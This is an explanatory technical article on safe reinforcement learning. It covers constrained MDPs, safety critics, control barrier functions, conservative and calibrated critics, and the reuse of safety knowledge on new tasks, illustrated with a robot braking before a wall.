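# Safety critics and safe meta-policies: reusing safety experience on new reinforcement learning tasks

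## Why learning a new task causes accidents, and what earlier experience can supply

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Because nobody tells the agent which action is right, it makes errors as it learns. When the agent is a machine in the physical world, some of those errors damage the machine or hurt people. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines safe reinforcement learning as the subfield that deals explicitly with safety constraints, both while agents learn and once they are in use.

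Some researchers in that subfield study how much an agent can learn from accidents that have already happened in a simulator, on an easier task or on another robot. One approach is to train a safety critic, which estimates how likely failure is after a given action, so that the agent can reject risky actions on a new task. Another is to train a safe meta-policy, a starting behaviour learned over many tasks so that it adapts to a new one without breaking its safety limits.

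### A robot that must stop before a wall

For example, a wheeled robot might have to drive down a corridor and stop at a mark just short of a wall. Its state $s$ is its distance from the wall and its speed. Its action $a$ is how hard it accelerates or brakes. The dynamics $P(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability of each next state, accounting for the effects of the tyres, floor and brakes. The reward $r(s,a)$ might be one point for every step the robot spends on the mark. The robot chooses its actions using a policy $\pi$, which assigns a probability to each action in each state.

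The value function measures how good a policy is from a given state. It is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0$ maximizes only the next reward, and that it gives more weight to later rewards as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A robot with $\gamma = 0$ would gain nothing from braking until the last step before a collision, when braking is too late.

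At the start the robot has no information about its brakes, so it has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it cannot predict. Reward alone gives it no reason to explore gently. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns more reward by driving fast, which raises its chance of a collision.

### Keeping harm apart from reward

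An engineer could subtract points for every collision, but then the size of the penalty would settle how many collisions a quicker trip is worth. The usual alternative is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which adds a separate safety cost $c(s,a)$ and a limit $d$ on its expected total:

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

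Here $J_r$ is the same sum with reward in place of cost, and both averages are over starting states drawn from a distribution $\rho$. A task is one such problem, with its own dynamics, reward, safety cost and starting states. A policy is feasible if it meets the task's limit.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write the safety constraint. This one is among the most popular, partly because it gives cost the same mathematical form as reward, so similar methods can handle both.

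Suppose the cost is 1 when the robot touches the wall and 0 otherwise, and a collision ends the run. Without discounting, the expected cost is the probability of a collision, so a limit of $d = 0.05$ allows up to one run in twenty to end in a collision. With discounting, later collisions count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision on step 200 counts as only 0.13, so a policy could crash on that step in more than a third of its runs and still satisfy the limit.

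### Learning what is dangerous takes failures

The CMDP defines what the robot should achieve, but the robot still has to find out which actions lead to the wall. The most direct evidence comes from safety incidents, such as touching the wall, falling or dropping an object. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that learning and safety seem to conflict, because an agent learns to be safe by visiting unsafe states. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes the same dilemma, in which an agent needs many examples of unsafe behaviour but fails to protect itself each time it generates one.

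Safety rules are hard to write by hand because a failure can become unavoidable before anything has visibly gone wrong. Suppose a robot is moving towards a wall at 2 metres per second, and its brakes take 4 metres per second off its speed every second. It needs half a metre to stop, so if it is 0.3 metres from the wall, it has touched nothing yet but no action can prevent a collision. A contact sensor registers the collision only after the decision that caused it. Srinivasan and colleagues designed their method to address this problem. Engineers can easily write a test for whether a robot has fallen over, but they have much more trouble specifying in advance every condition that leads to a fall. The agent therefore gets the simple test and has to work backwards from failures to the decisions that caused them.

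That can take a lot of experience. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) cites a lower bound for ordinary reinforcement learning without earlier training. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value, a learner needs at least on the order of $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|/\varepsilon^2$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples this bound, and a real robot could crash while collecting any of the samples.

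An algorithm designed for CMDPs does not necessarily help during this period either. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that primal-dual methods, a popular family that adjusts the policy and a penalty weight on cost together, do not guarantee that the constraint holds during training.

The solution is to collect failures where they do little damage. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest using simulation, a slow-moving robot, a session with a human present, or existing records of incidents such as car accidents. Tasks that supply this experience are called source tasks, and the new task is the target task. However, settings where crashes do little damage usually differ from those where crashes are serious.

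### What can differ between source and target

Ni and Kamgarpour use a distance between tasks that lists the possible differences:

$$D = \max\{\Delta_r,\ \Delta_c,\ \Delta_\rho,\ \Delta_P\}$$

Here $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_c$ are the largest gaps in reward and in safety cost at any state and action. $\Delta_\rho$ is the total variation between the starting-state distributions, which is half the summed absolute difference between them. $\Delta_P$ is the largest total variation between the dynamics at any state and action. The distance is the largest of these four terms, so a big change in reward and a big change in dynamics can produce the same distance, although they are very different for safety.

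| What changes | In the corridor | Effect on earlier safety knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The robot now earns more for arriving quickly | Any given policy keeps its old expected cost, but the robot will learn a different policy |
| Dynamics | A wet floor cuts braking to a quarter | The wall has not moved, but stopping from 2 metres per second takes 2 metres instead of 0.5 |
| Safety cost | A new rule forbids coming within a metre of the wall | Old records describe the motion correctly and label some unsafe states as safe |
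| Starting states | Runs begin closer to the wall, or at higher speed | Old records may hold nothing about these states, and from some of them no action avoids the wall |

A policy's expected cost depends on the dynamics, the cost function, the starting states and the discount factor, but not on the reward. If only the reward changes, a policy that was feasible on the source task is also feasible on the target task, though it may earn little of the new reward.

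Methods differ in how much change they are designed for. Srinivasan and colleagues let the dynamics, reward and starting states differ but keep the same test for a safety incident. Luo and colleagues vary only the dynamics. They reason that the states that count as failures stay the same, while the behaviour that leads to them may change a great deal, as in the wet floor example.

### Four strengths of safety claim

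"Safe on new tasks" can mean several things, and the differences matter more than the shared word suggests.

Task-averaged safety is the weakest. Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the task-averaged constraint violation over $T$ tasks as

$$\bar{R}_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}[J_{c,i}(\hat\pi_i)] - d_i\Big)$$

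where $\hat\pi_i$ is the policy the agent ends up with on task $i$. The terms carry a sign, so caution on one task pays for recklessness on another. Take ten floors with a limit of 0.05 each. If the robot's expected cost is 0.01 on nine of them and 0.40 on the tenth, the average is 0.049 and the claim holds, although on the tenth floor the robot exceeds its limit eightfold.

Safety for every task closes that loophole by requiring $J_{c,i}(\pi_i) \le d_i$ for each task $i$ separately. *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Zhu, 2025) imposes a condition of this kind on the meta-policy, with an adjustable tolerance added to the limit.

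As an agent adapts to a target task, it runs through a sequence of policies $\pi_0, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$. Anytime safety requires every one of them to be feasible. Ni and Kamgarpour call this property "safe exploration". In practice, the guarantee usually holds only with some probability. Mestres and colleagues prove that an update turns a safe policy into another safe policy with at least a chosen probability. If that probability is 0.99, the guaranteed probability that all policies stay safe through a hundred updates is only about 37 percent, so a long adaptation needs a per-update probability much closer to 1.

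State-wise safety replaces the limit on the expected total cost with a bound $w$ on the cost at every step of every run: $c(s_t,a_t) \le w$ for all $t$. This matters when a low average cost is not enough, as in Zhao and colleagues' example of a robot that holds a glass and may let go only once the glass is on a stable surface.

Safety for every task implies task-averaged safety, because an average of numbers at or below zero is also at or below zero. The converse is false, as the example of the ten floors shows. Anytime safety implies that the final policy is feasible, because the final policy is part of the sequence, but a learner can crash during training and still end with a feasible policy. Anytime safety on one task does not guarantee safety on the next.

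State-wise safety implies the CMDP limit for the same policy when the limit is loose enough. A cost of at most $w$ per step adds up to at most $w/(1-\gamma)$, so any $d$ at or above that figure holds automatically. If the only permitted cost is zero, any non-negative limit will do. Going the other way, a limit of 0.05 still lets some runs end in the wall. (The exception is a limit of exactly zero with costs that are never negative, where the expected total can be zero only if the robot almost never incurs any cost.)

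Neither state-wise safety nor anytime safety implies the other. Some methods reach state-wise safety only after learning has converged, and Zhao and colleagues separate these from methods that maintain it throughout training. Conversely, if the robot adapts through twenty policies, drives fifty runs with each, and has a 5 percent chance of a collision on each run, every policy meets a limit of 0.05, but the robot can still expect about fifty collisions.

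A state-wise safety claim can also be true overall even if the agent is unsafe on a particular task. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, require safety at every step with high probability, taken over both the random choice of task and the agent's behaviour. If one floor in a hundred is icy and the robot always crashes on it, a claim that the robot is safe with 99 percent probability can still be true.

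### Learning to adapt

Training on many tasks at once could just produce a compromise that suits none of them. Meta-learning aims at something else, a starting point from which the agent learns each new task quickly. The standard form is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. It assumes a task distribution $p(\mathcal{T})$ from which both the training tasks and the new task come. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the policy and $\mathcal{L}_i$ the loss on task $i$, which in reinforcement learning is the negative of expected reward. One gradient step of size $\alpha$ gives

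$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$$

and MAML looks for the $\theta$ that does best after that step:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{\mathcal{T}_i \sim p(\mathcal{T})} \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i')$$

In each training iteration, the algorithm samples some tasks, takes a trial step on each, measures the loss at the updated parameters, and then adjusts the original $\theta$ to reduce those losses.

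The objective scores the policy only after the gradient step, which is a serious omission for safety. Let $\theta$ be the distance from the wall at which the robot brakes, let $m_i$ be the best such distance on floor $i$, and let the loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - m_i)^2$. The gradient is $\theta - m_i$, so one step with $\alpha = 1$ reaches $m_i$ exactly from any starting $\theta$. A robot that starts out braking three metres from the wall, which is safe on both the dry and the wet floor, therefore scores no better than one that starts at $\theta = 0$ and drives straight into the wall.

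On a real target task, the agent estimates the gradient from a handful of runs with the unadapted $\theta$, and any harm they cause is real. Finn and colleagues point out that each further gradient step needs fresh runs with the current policy. A meta-policy meant to be safe therefore needs constraints on the starting parameters and on every intermediate policy, in addition to a good final policy.

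### What an agent can bring with it

The most direct way to reuse earlier experience is to carry over a safety critic, which estimates risk. Its estimate doesn't include reward, so a robot with a new goal can still use it. But the chance of hitting the wall depends on the brakes and on how the robot behaves after the current action, and both may change on the target task.

A protective policy is cruder than a safety critic but may transfer better to new tasks. Luo and colleagues pair their safety critic with a recovery policy, which takes over when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold. On a wet floor, the critic's risk estimates may be wrong while braking as hard as possible is still the right emergency action, though something still has to trigger it in time.

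A starting policy, or meta-policy, carries over the behaviour itself, which the agent then adjusts with data from the new task. Its safety depends on how well it behaves before that adjustment and on how closely the new task resembles the training tasks.

The agent can also bring a way of inferring which task it faces. It might tap the brakes early in the corridor, compare the loss of speed with what it would expect on a dry or wet floor, and change its behaviour without updating any parameters. Li and colleagues observe that, for such an agent, the same physical state can have different safety guarantees depending on what the agent believes about the task. A robot travelling at 2 metres per second, one metre from the wall, can stop with half a metre to spare on the dry floor but can no longer avoid a collision on the wet floor.

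## What a safety critic estimates and how it restrains an agent

A safety critic gives each action in each state a number between 0 and 1. The number is higher when failure is more likely or would come sooner. Suppose the robot in the corridor is driving at 2 metres per second and is 0.52 metres from the wall. It needs half a metre to stop, so it can still stop in time if it brakes immediately. If it makes fifty decisions a second and coasts for one of them, it will be 0.48 metres from the wall and will hit it 0.4 seconds later, even if it then brakes fully. A good safety critic therefore gives coasting a high value at 0.52 metres and braking a low one.

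### From a failure test to a risk estimate

Srinivasan and colleagues build their critic from the simple failure test they give the agent. Let $\mathcal{I}(s)$ be 1 if state $s$ is a failure and 0 otherwise, and let the first failure end the run. Let $\tau$ be the number of steps until that failure, with $\tau = 0$ if the current state is already a failure and $\tau = \infty$ if failure never comes. For a policy $\pi$, the critic estimates

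$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\gamma^{\tau} \,\big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\big]$$

A failure on the next step contributes $\gamma$, a failure ten steps from now contributes $\gamma^{10}$, and a run that never fails contributes 0. This contribution is the discounted cost of a CMDP whose cost is 1 at the first failure and 0 everywhere else. Engineers can set the critic's discount factor separately from the one for reward.

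If the current state is not a failure, $\tau$ is one more than the number of steps counted from the next state. The critic's value is therefore $\gamma$ times its average value one step later:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathcal{I}(s) + (1-\mathcal{I}(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P,\ a'\sim\pi}\big[Q^\pi(s',a')\big]$$

This is a Bellman equation, the standard way in reinforcement learning to define a value through the value one step later. It lets the agent learn from single steps of experience. Srinivasan and colleagues train a neural network with parameters $\psi$ to shrink the squared gap between the two sides:

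$$L(\psi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_\psi(s,a) - \mathcal{I}(s) - (1-\mathcal{I}(s))\,\gamma\, Q_{\bar\psi}(s',a')\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\bar\psi$ is a delayed copy of the parameters, which keeps the target steady while $\psi$ changes. A collision first raises the estimate for the action just before it. Later updates carry the increase back, one step at a time, to the decision to coast.

### The probability of failing before a random stop

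The discount factor $\gamma$ can be interpreted as the probability that the run continues after each step, whatever the robot does. The run lasts long enough for a failure due on step $\tau$ to happen with probability $\gamma^\tau$. The critic's value is then exactly the probability that the robot fails before the run ends at random.

Li and colleagues prove the equivalent result for staying safe. The idea appeared in earlier work. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) treats discounted rewards as rewards over a run of random length, and *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies the same interpretation to agents that must reach a goal while avoiding failure.

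The random stop matters a great deal in practice. Suppose a robot has a loose wheel and a constant chance $p = 0.01$ of failing on every step, and the critic uses $\gamma = 0.9$. Its value is

$$Q = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, p\,(1-p)^{k-1} = \frac{\gamma p}{1-\gamma(1-p)} = \frac{0.009}{0.109} \approx 0.083$$

With a risk threshold of 0.1, this action passes because its value is 0.083. But the probability of failure within 100 steps is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 percent. Both figures are correct, but the value counts only failures before the random stop, which comes after nine steps on average. Checking again on every step doesn't help, because the value stays at 0.083 until the robot fails, so the critic never blocks anything.

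### Choosing the discount factor and the threshold

The table compares three discount factors, all with a threshold of 0.1. Coasting 0.52 metres from the wall is certain to cause a collision on step 21.

| $\gamma$ | Average steps before the random stop | Value for a constant 1% risk per step | Value for coasting | Largest constant risk per step that passes | Chance of failure within 100 steps at that risk |
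|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.023 | 0.0006 | 4.8% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.083 | 0.11 | 1.2% | 71% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.11% | 11% |

Srinivasan and colleagues use a threshold of 0.1 and, by default, $\gamma = 0.7$, including for a four-legged robot whose episodes last 500 steps. With these settings, an action that leads to certain failure seven steps later has a value of 0.082, which is below the threshold, so the action is allowed. That may be acceptable if the robot can always avoid failure within six steps. But these settings don't protect against a constant small risk, or protect a robot that has to start braking twenty steps ahead.

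So the discount factor should depend on how long before a failure the agent has to act, and the threshold on how much risk is tolerable over the length of the agent's run. Lowering the threshold is a poor substitute for raising $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, if the risk per step is constant, keeping the total risk below 10 percent over 100 steps requires a threshold of about 0.009. That threshold would still allow an action that leads to certain failure 45 steps later, and the network would have to distinguish values in the third decimal place.

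With $\gamma = 1$, the critic would estimate the plain probability of ever failing, but its Bellman equation can then have several solutions. For a robot that stays parked far from the wall forever, the equation becomes $Q = Q$, which any number solves. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it becomes $Q = 0.99\,Q$, which only 0 solves. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano and Min, 2024) describes this problem in general, and also explains that without discounting, repeated updates need not bring an estimate closer to the right solution. Even below 1, a high $\gamma$ slows learning. A full pass of exact updates multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, which guarantees that the error halves within seven passes at 0.9 but only within 69 at 0.99.

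Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, describe the same conflict in a related critic, which predicts the worst safety margin a robot will ever reach. Its predictions are accurate only when $\gamma$ is near 1, but $\gamma$ must stay below 1 for training to be stable. Their method looks ahead through recorded experience for a random number of steps, 100 on average in their main setting, and uses the critic's own estimate at the end only some of the time. This lets one parameter set how far ahead the critic looks while another keeps training stable.

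A fixed horizon is easier to interpret. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) labels each state by whether a walking robot fails within the next $H$ steps, and trains the critic to predict that label. For the robot with the loose wheel and $H = 100$, an accurate critic would estimate the risk at 63 percent. Ju and colleagues found that longer horizons work better against failures that develop slowly, but make the critic harder to train and can make the robot too cautious when conditions change.

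### What the estimate assumes about later actions

The Bellman equation includes the next action $a'$, so every estimate depends on an assumption about how the agent will act afterwards. That assumption determines whether the estimate is still correct when the reward changes.

Many critics assume that the agent will keep following its current policy. Suppose the robot is 0.6 metres from the wall at 2 metres per second and coasts for one step. If its policy then brakes hard, it stops in time and the critic's value is 0. Now suppose a new reward favours speed, and the robot learns a policy that never brakes. Coasting for that step now leads to a collision on step 15, which at $\gamma = 0.99$ has a value of 0.86, but the old critic still gives 0. Its estimate is wrong only because the policy has changed.

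Srinivasan and colleagues instead evaluate the policy that the critic itself restrains. They do so because training data include reckless behaviour from early on, which makes even a careful first action look dangerous because of what followed it. If later actions also have to pass the critic, the estimate for a careful action no longer reflects that recklessness. With an exact critic, every permitted action has a value of at most the threshold $\epsilon$, so the restrained policy's discounted risk is also at most $\epsilon$. But a new reward changes which of the permitted actions the agent prefers, so the old values may no longer be exact. Their implementation also departs from the definition by computing training targets with actions from the unrestrained policy, because the critic at first overestimates risk so much that it would reject most safe actions.

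A critic can also assume the safest possible behaviour from the next step on:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathcal{I}(s) + (1-\mathcal{I}(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\Big[\min_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

Neither the reward nor the task policy appears in this equation, so an exact $Q^*$ remains exact when only the reward changes. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, use a differently scaled critic of this type and can replace the task policy without retraining the critic. They prove that, in systems without randomness, an exact critic keeps the agent among the states from which it can always avoid failure. Castellano and Min study a yes-or-no critic for such systems. Apart from one spurious solution, the solutions to its equation describe the largest sets of states from which the agent can always avoid failure.

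The drawback is that a low $Q^*$ means only that the risk is low if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. Suppose the loose wheel is dangerous only when the robot drives fast. One fast step has $Q^* = 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$, because the critic assumes the robot will drive slowly afterwards. If the robot drives fast on every step, each step passes even a strict threshold of 0.01, but the robot has a 63 percent chance of failing within 100 steps. When the dynamics are random, the critic that transfers best to a new reward can therefore badly underestimate the risk of the behaviour it permits.

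### How the estimate changes what the agent does

The most direct use is masking, which removes risky actions from the policy's choices:

$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) \propto \begin{cases}\pi(a \mid s) & \text{if } Q(s,a) \le \epsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a robot's policy would accelerate with probability 0.5, coast with probability 0.3 and brake with probability 0.2, and the critic's values for these actions are 0.4, 0.08 and 0.01. A threshold of 0.1 rules out accelerating, and rescaling the remaining probabilities gives 0.6 for coasting and 0.4 for braking.

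When actions are continuous, such as motor torques, the agent samples some candidates and discards those whose estimated risk is above the threshold. If none remain, Srinivasan and colleagues have the agent take the candidate with the lowest estimated risk. They report that such actions usually steady the robot but limit the reward it can earn in the rest of the episode. During pre-training, where failures do little harm, they have the agent choose actions just under the threshold to collect the most data for the critic about where the boundary lies.

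Masking changes what the agent does without changing what its policy prefers, and a policy that keeps proposing forbidden actions wastes its experience. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore also add the critic to the training objective through a Lagrange multiplier $\nu$, a penalty weight that training adjusts. Leaving out a term that encourages exploration, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \min_{\nu \ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) + \nu\,(\epsilon - Q(s,a))\big]$$

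When the average estimated risk is above $\epsilon$, the weight grows and pushes the policy towards safer actions. When the average is below $\epsilon$, the weight shrinks towards zero. But the average can be low even when some states are very risky. If the estimated risk is 0.02 in nine states out of ten and 0.7 in the tenth, the average is 0.088, so a threshold of 0.1 puts no pressure on the policy to fix the tenth. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using a separate weight for each state and action. Masking avoids it too, which is a good reason to combine the two.

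The critic can also trigger a switch to another controller. In Sue and colleagues' filter, the agent takes the action with the best safety value whenever its own choice fails the safety test. Other systems, such as Luo and colleagues', switch to a separately trained recovery policy.

Ju and colleagues make a smaller intervention. They calculate the minimum change to the proposed action that makes it satisfy a condition on predicted safety. They also apply this correction during training and penalise the policy for actions that need correcting, because a policy trained without the correction can end up in unfamiliar situations once its actions start being changed.

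### Reward critics, shields and control barrier functions

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses critics, which estimate future reward. If the reward includes a penalty for failure, the critic combines progress and danger in a single number. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* explains that the weight on safety in the reward has no straightforward relation to the probability of staying safe, and that a large weight can produce an agent that is safe because it never attempts the goal. Sue and colleagues add that discounting shrinks future penalties, so a state from which a collision is inevitable can receive a similar value to a safe one if the collision is still far off. They make the penalty grow with time to cancel this effect.

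A hand-specified shield is a rule that uses its designer's knowledge to block actions. In the corridor, the rule might be to brake whenever the stopping distance, $v^2/8$ for speed $v$, comes close to the distance from the wall. This rule works from the start and needs no collisions, but the designer has to know how strong the brakes are. A safety critic doesn't need that knowledge, but it does need a failure test and enough failures to learn from. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) combines the two approaches in a shield with a learned critic for options, which are courses of action that last several steps. The chance of staying safe throughout can be tiny, so to make small probabilities easier to represent, the critic's network produces a number between 0 and 1 and raises it to the second or fourth power.

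A control barrier function measures a safety margin and limits how quickly the agent may use it up. In the corridor it could be $h = x - v^2/8$, the distance $x$ from the wall minus the stopping distance. The agent may take an action only if

$$h(s') \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s)$$

for some $\eta$ between 0 and 1. With $\eta = 0.1$, a robot one metre from the wall at 2 metres per second has $h = 0.5$ and may coast for a step, which leaves 0.46. At 0.6 metres it has $h = 0.1$, and coasting would leave 0.06, below the required 0.09, so it has to brake. If $h$ starts out positive and the agent always satisfies the condition, $h$ never becomes negative.

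This guarantee is stronger than a learned critic's, but it depends on a correct $h$. On the wet floor, $v^2/8$ understates the real stopping distance, so the guarantee fails. Ju and colleagues object that a condition on a single step can miss failures that take several steps to develop, such as a loss of balance after a push. The value of $h$ is a margin in metres, so it does not give a probability.

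### Conservative safety critics

All of these uses depend on the critic being right, and early in training it is often wrong. The most harmful errors are estimates that are too low, because the agent then acts on them. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, dealt with this by making the critic overestimate risk on purpose. They add a term with weight $\alpha$ to the usual loss:

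$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the store of past experience. Minimising this term lowers the estimates for actions in the data and raises them for actions the current policy would choose, so actions that the policy favours but has rarely tried get a higher estimated risk.

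The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. With a lookup table instead of a network, and with the usual factor of one half on the squared error, the estimate after one exact update is

$$\hat Q(s,a) = y(s,a) + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

where $y$ is the ordinary target and $\beta$ is how often the action appears in the data for that state. Take $\alpha = 0.05$, the smallest of three values they tried, and an action with a target of 0.08. If the policy chooses it twice as often as the data do, the estimate rises to 0.13 and a threshold of 0.1 blocks it. If the policy chooses it half as often, the estimate falls to 0.055. The estimate is therefore cautious on average over the policy's choices, but it can be too low for an individual action.

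Their main theorem limits the probability of failure $V_C$ after each policy update. With high probability,

$$V_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le \chi + \zeta + B - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}, \qquad B = \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2\delta}$$

$\chi$ is the limit the designer wants. $\zeta$ is the error from measuring the old failure rate on a finite sample, and it shrinks with more data. $\Delta$ is the average overestimate, and a larger one tightens the bound. $B$ accounts for the change of policy. It depends on $\delta$, which limits how far one update may move the policy, and $\epsilon_C$, which is the largest change in risk, over all states, from following the new policy for one step.

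In the experiments $\gamma$ was 0.99 and $\delta$ was 0.01, and at these settings the bound guarantees nothing unless $\epsilon_C$ is very small. Nobody can calculate $\epsilon_C$ before the update, and the only general limit that Bharadhwaj and colleagues can give for it is 2. With $\epsilon_C$ at 2, $B$ is about 2,800, but the theorem bounds a probability, which can't exceed 1. To cancel $B$, $\Delta$ would have to be about 28, but they cap the critic's output at 1. The theorem does show which quantities matter.

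The experiments are better evidence. In simulation, agents had to steer a point and a car around traps, push a block with a robot arm in two tasks, and walk on four legs. They had up to 50 percent fewer catastrophic failures during training than agents using earlier safe exploration methods, with comparable or better reward. Each result covers only four random seeds. Failures occurred even with $\chi = 0$, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training. The average failure rate took about 500 episodes to drop below the chosen limit.

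Caution reduces an agent's reward. In experiments by Bharadhwaj and colleagues, stricter safety limits made reward rise more slowly, as their theory also predicts. If the critic overestimates risk too much, no action passes and the agent stops moving. To prevent this, they sample at most 100 candidate actions and then run the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if it is above the threshold. They acknowledge that this breaks their safety guarantee early in training.

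That fallback may matter more than it seems, because the threshold is very strict. It is set to $(1-\gamma)(\chi - \hat V_C)$, where $\hat V_C$ is the failure rate in the previous round of training. With $\chi = 0.03$, the threshold can never exceed 0.0003. If more than 3 percent of the previous episodes failed, the threshold is negative and no probability can meet it. The agent then always takes the candidate that the critic rates safest, so its safety depends on whether the critic ranks actions correctly.

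### Calibration

A critic is calibrated if its estimates match the actual frequency of failure, so that one in ten of the actions it rates at 0.1 leads to failure before the random stop. Conservative critics are deliberately uncalibrated. More recent methods are designed to keep the critic calibrated, or at least to find thresholds that work when it isn't.

Jang and colleagues argue that critics based on barrier functions or worst-case margins are not calibrated to the real probability of staying safe, which can make agents needlessly cautious. They also criticise artificial discount factors for weakening the guarantees that critics are supposed to provide. But without a discount, most noisy systems fail eventually, so the probability of staying safe forever is zero in every state and cannot rank anything. Their solution is to learn how fast safety decays. Under a fixed policy and some mild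 conditions, the probability of surviving $t$ steps from state $s$ approaches

$$Z(t,s) \approx c\,\phi(s)\,\kappa^t$$

where $c$ is a constant. The rate $\kappa$ describes the policy as a whole, and $\phi(s)$ describes how safe a state is compared with others. For the robot with the loose wheel, $\kappa$ is 0.99, and the 63 percent risk over 100 steps follows directly. However, Jang and colleagues scale $\phi$ so that its largest value is 1, which makes it a relative score. It needs the constant and the rate before it gives a probability.

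Jang and colleagues tested a version of $\phi$ that also scores actions on a robot arm that had to pour almonds into a pan without spilling them. The robot sampled 50 candidate actions at each step. Choosing actions with higher scores generally made it safer, but always choosing the tenth-best action worked better than always choosing the best. They attribute this to unreliable scores for actions unlike any in the training data. They ran only 20 trials per setting, but the explanation is plausible, because an agent that searches many candidates for the lowest risk also tends to find the ones whose risk the critic underestimates most. They also warn that their method can overestimate safety early in training, while the policy is still changing.

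Ju and colleagues guard against such errors by training several critics from different random parameters and relying on the more pessimistic ones. If five critics estimate the chance of staying safe at 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.9 and 0.6, the mean is 0.89, but the mean of the lowest two is 0.75. They also store unsafe examples separately and include a fixed share of them in every training batch, so that the critic keeps learning from failures as they become rare. They say this helps maintain calibration, but it can also distort it. If 1 percent of states are unsafe and half of each batch is unsafe, a state with a real risk of 1 percent will appear to have a risk of 50 percent. The critic can still rank states by risk, but a threshold based on the literal probability will no longer work.

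Researchers often tune the threshold to fit the critic. The filter that Sue and colleagues built should in theory use a threshold of 0, but for a simulated car they used 67.38, which they found by a parameter search. *SEVI* (2026), a method for robots that learn in the real world, sets its thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed runs. Its risk thresholds were 0.44 for plucking a block, 0.61 for moving a nut and 0.65 for inserting a USB plug. Moving the risk threshold and a second one for uncertainty by 20 percent changed success rates by less than 9 percent on every task, so the method does not depend on exact values. But setting them this way takes 50 failures, so on a new task where failures do serious damage, an engineer would have to keep the old threshold and hope that the critic's errors have not changed.

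## Reusing a safety critic unchanged on a new task

The simplest way to reuse a safety critic is to train it on a source task, freeze it, and let it restrict the agent's actions on the target task. Srinivasan and colleagues do this in Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL). The two tasks have the same states, actions and failure test. SQRL also reuses the policy from the source task and retrains it for the new reward, but does not update the critic on the target task.

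### Pre-training where failures do little harm

During pre-training, the agent practises a simpler or safer task, where a failure only ends the episode. It trains its policy by acting without restrictions and learning with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that rewards varied behaviour as well as success. It trains the safety critic on extra episodes in which the current critic blocks risky actions, and keeps these in a separate, smaller store of recent episodes.

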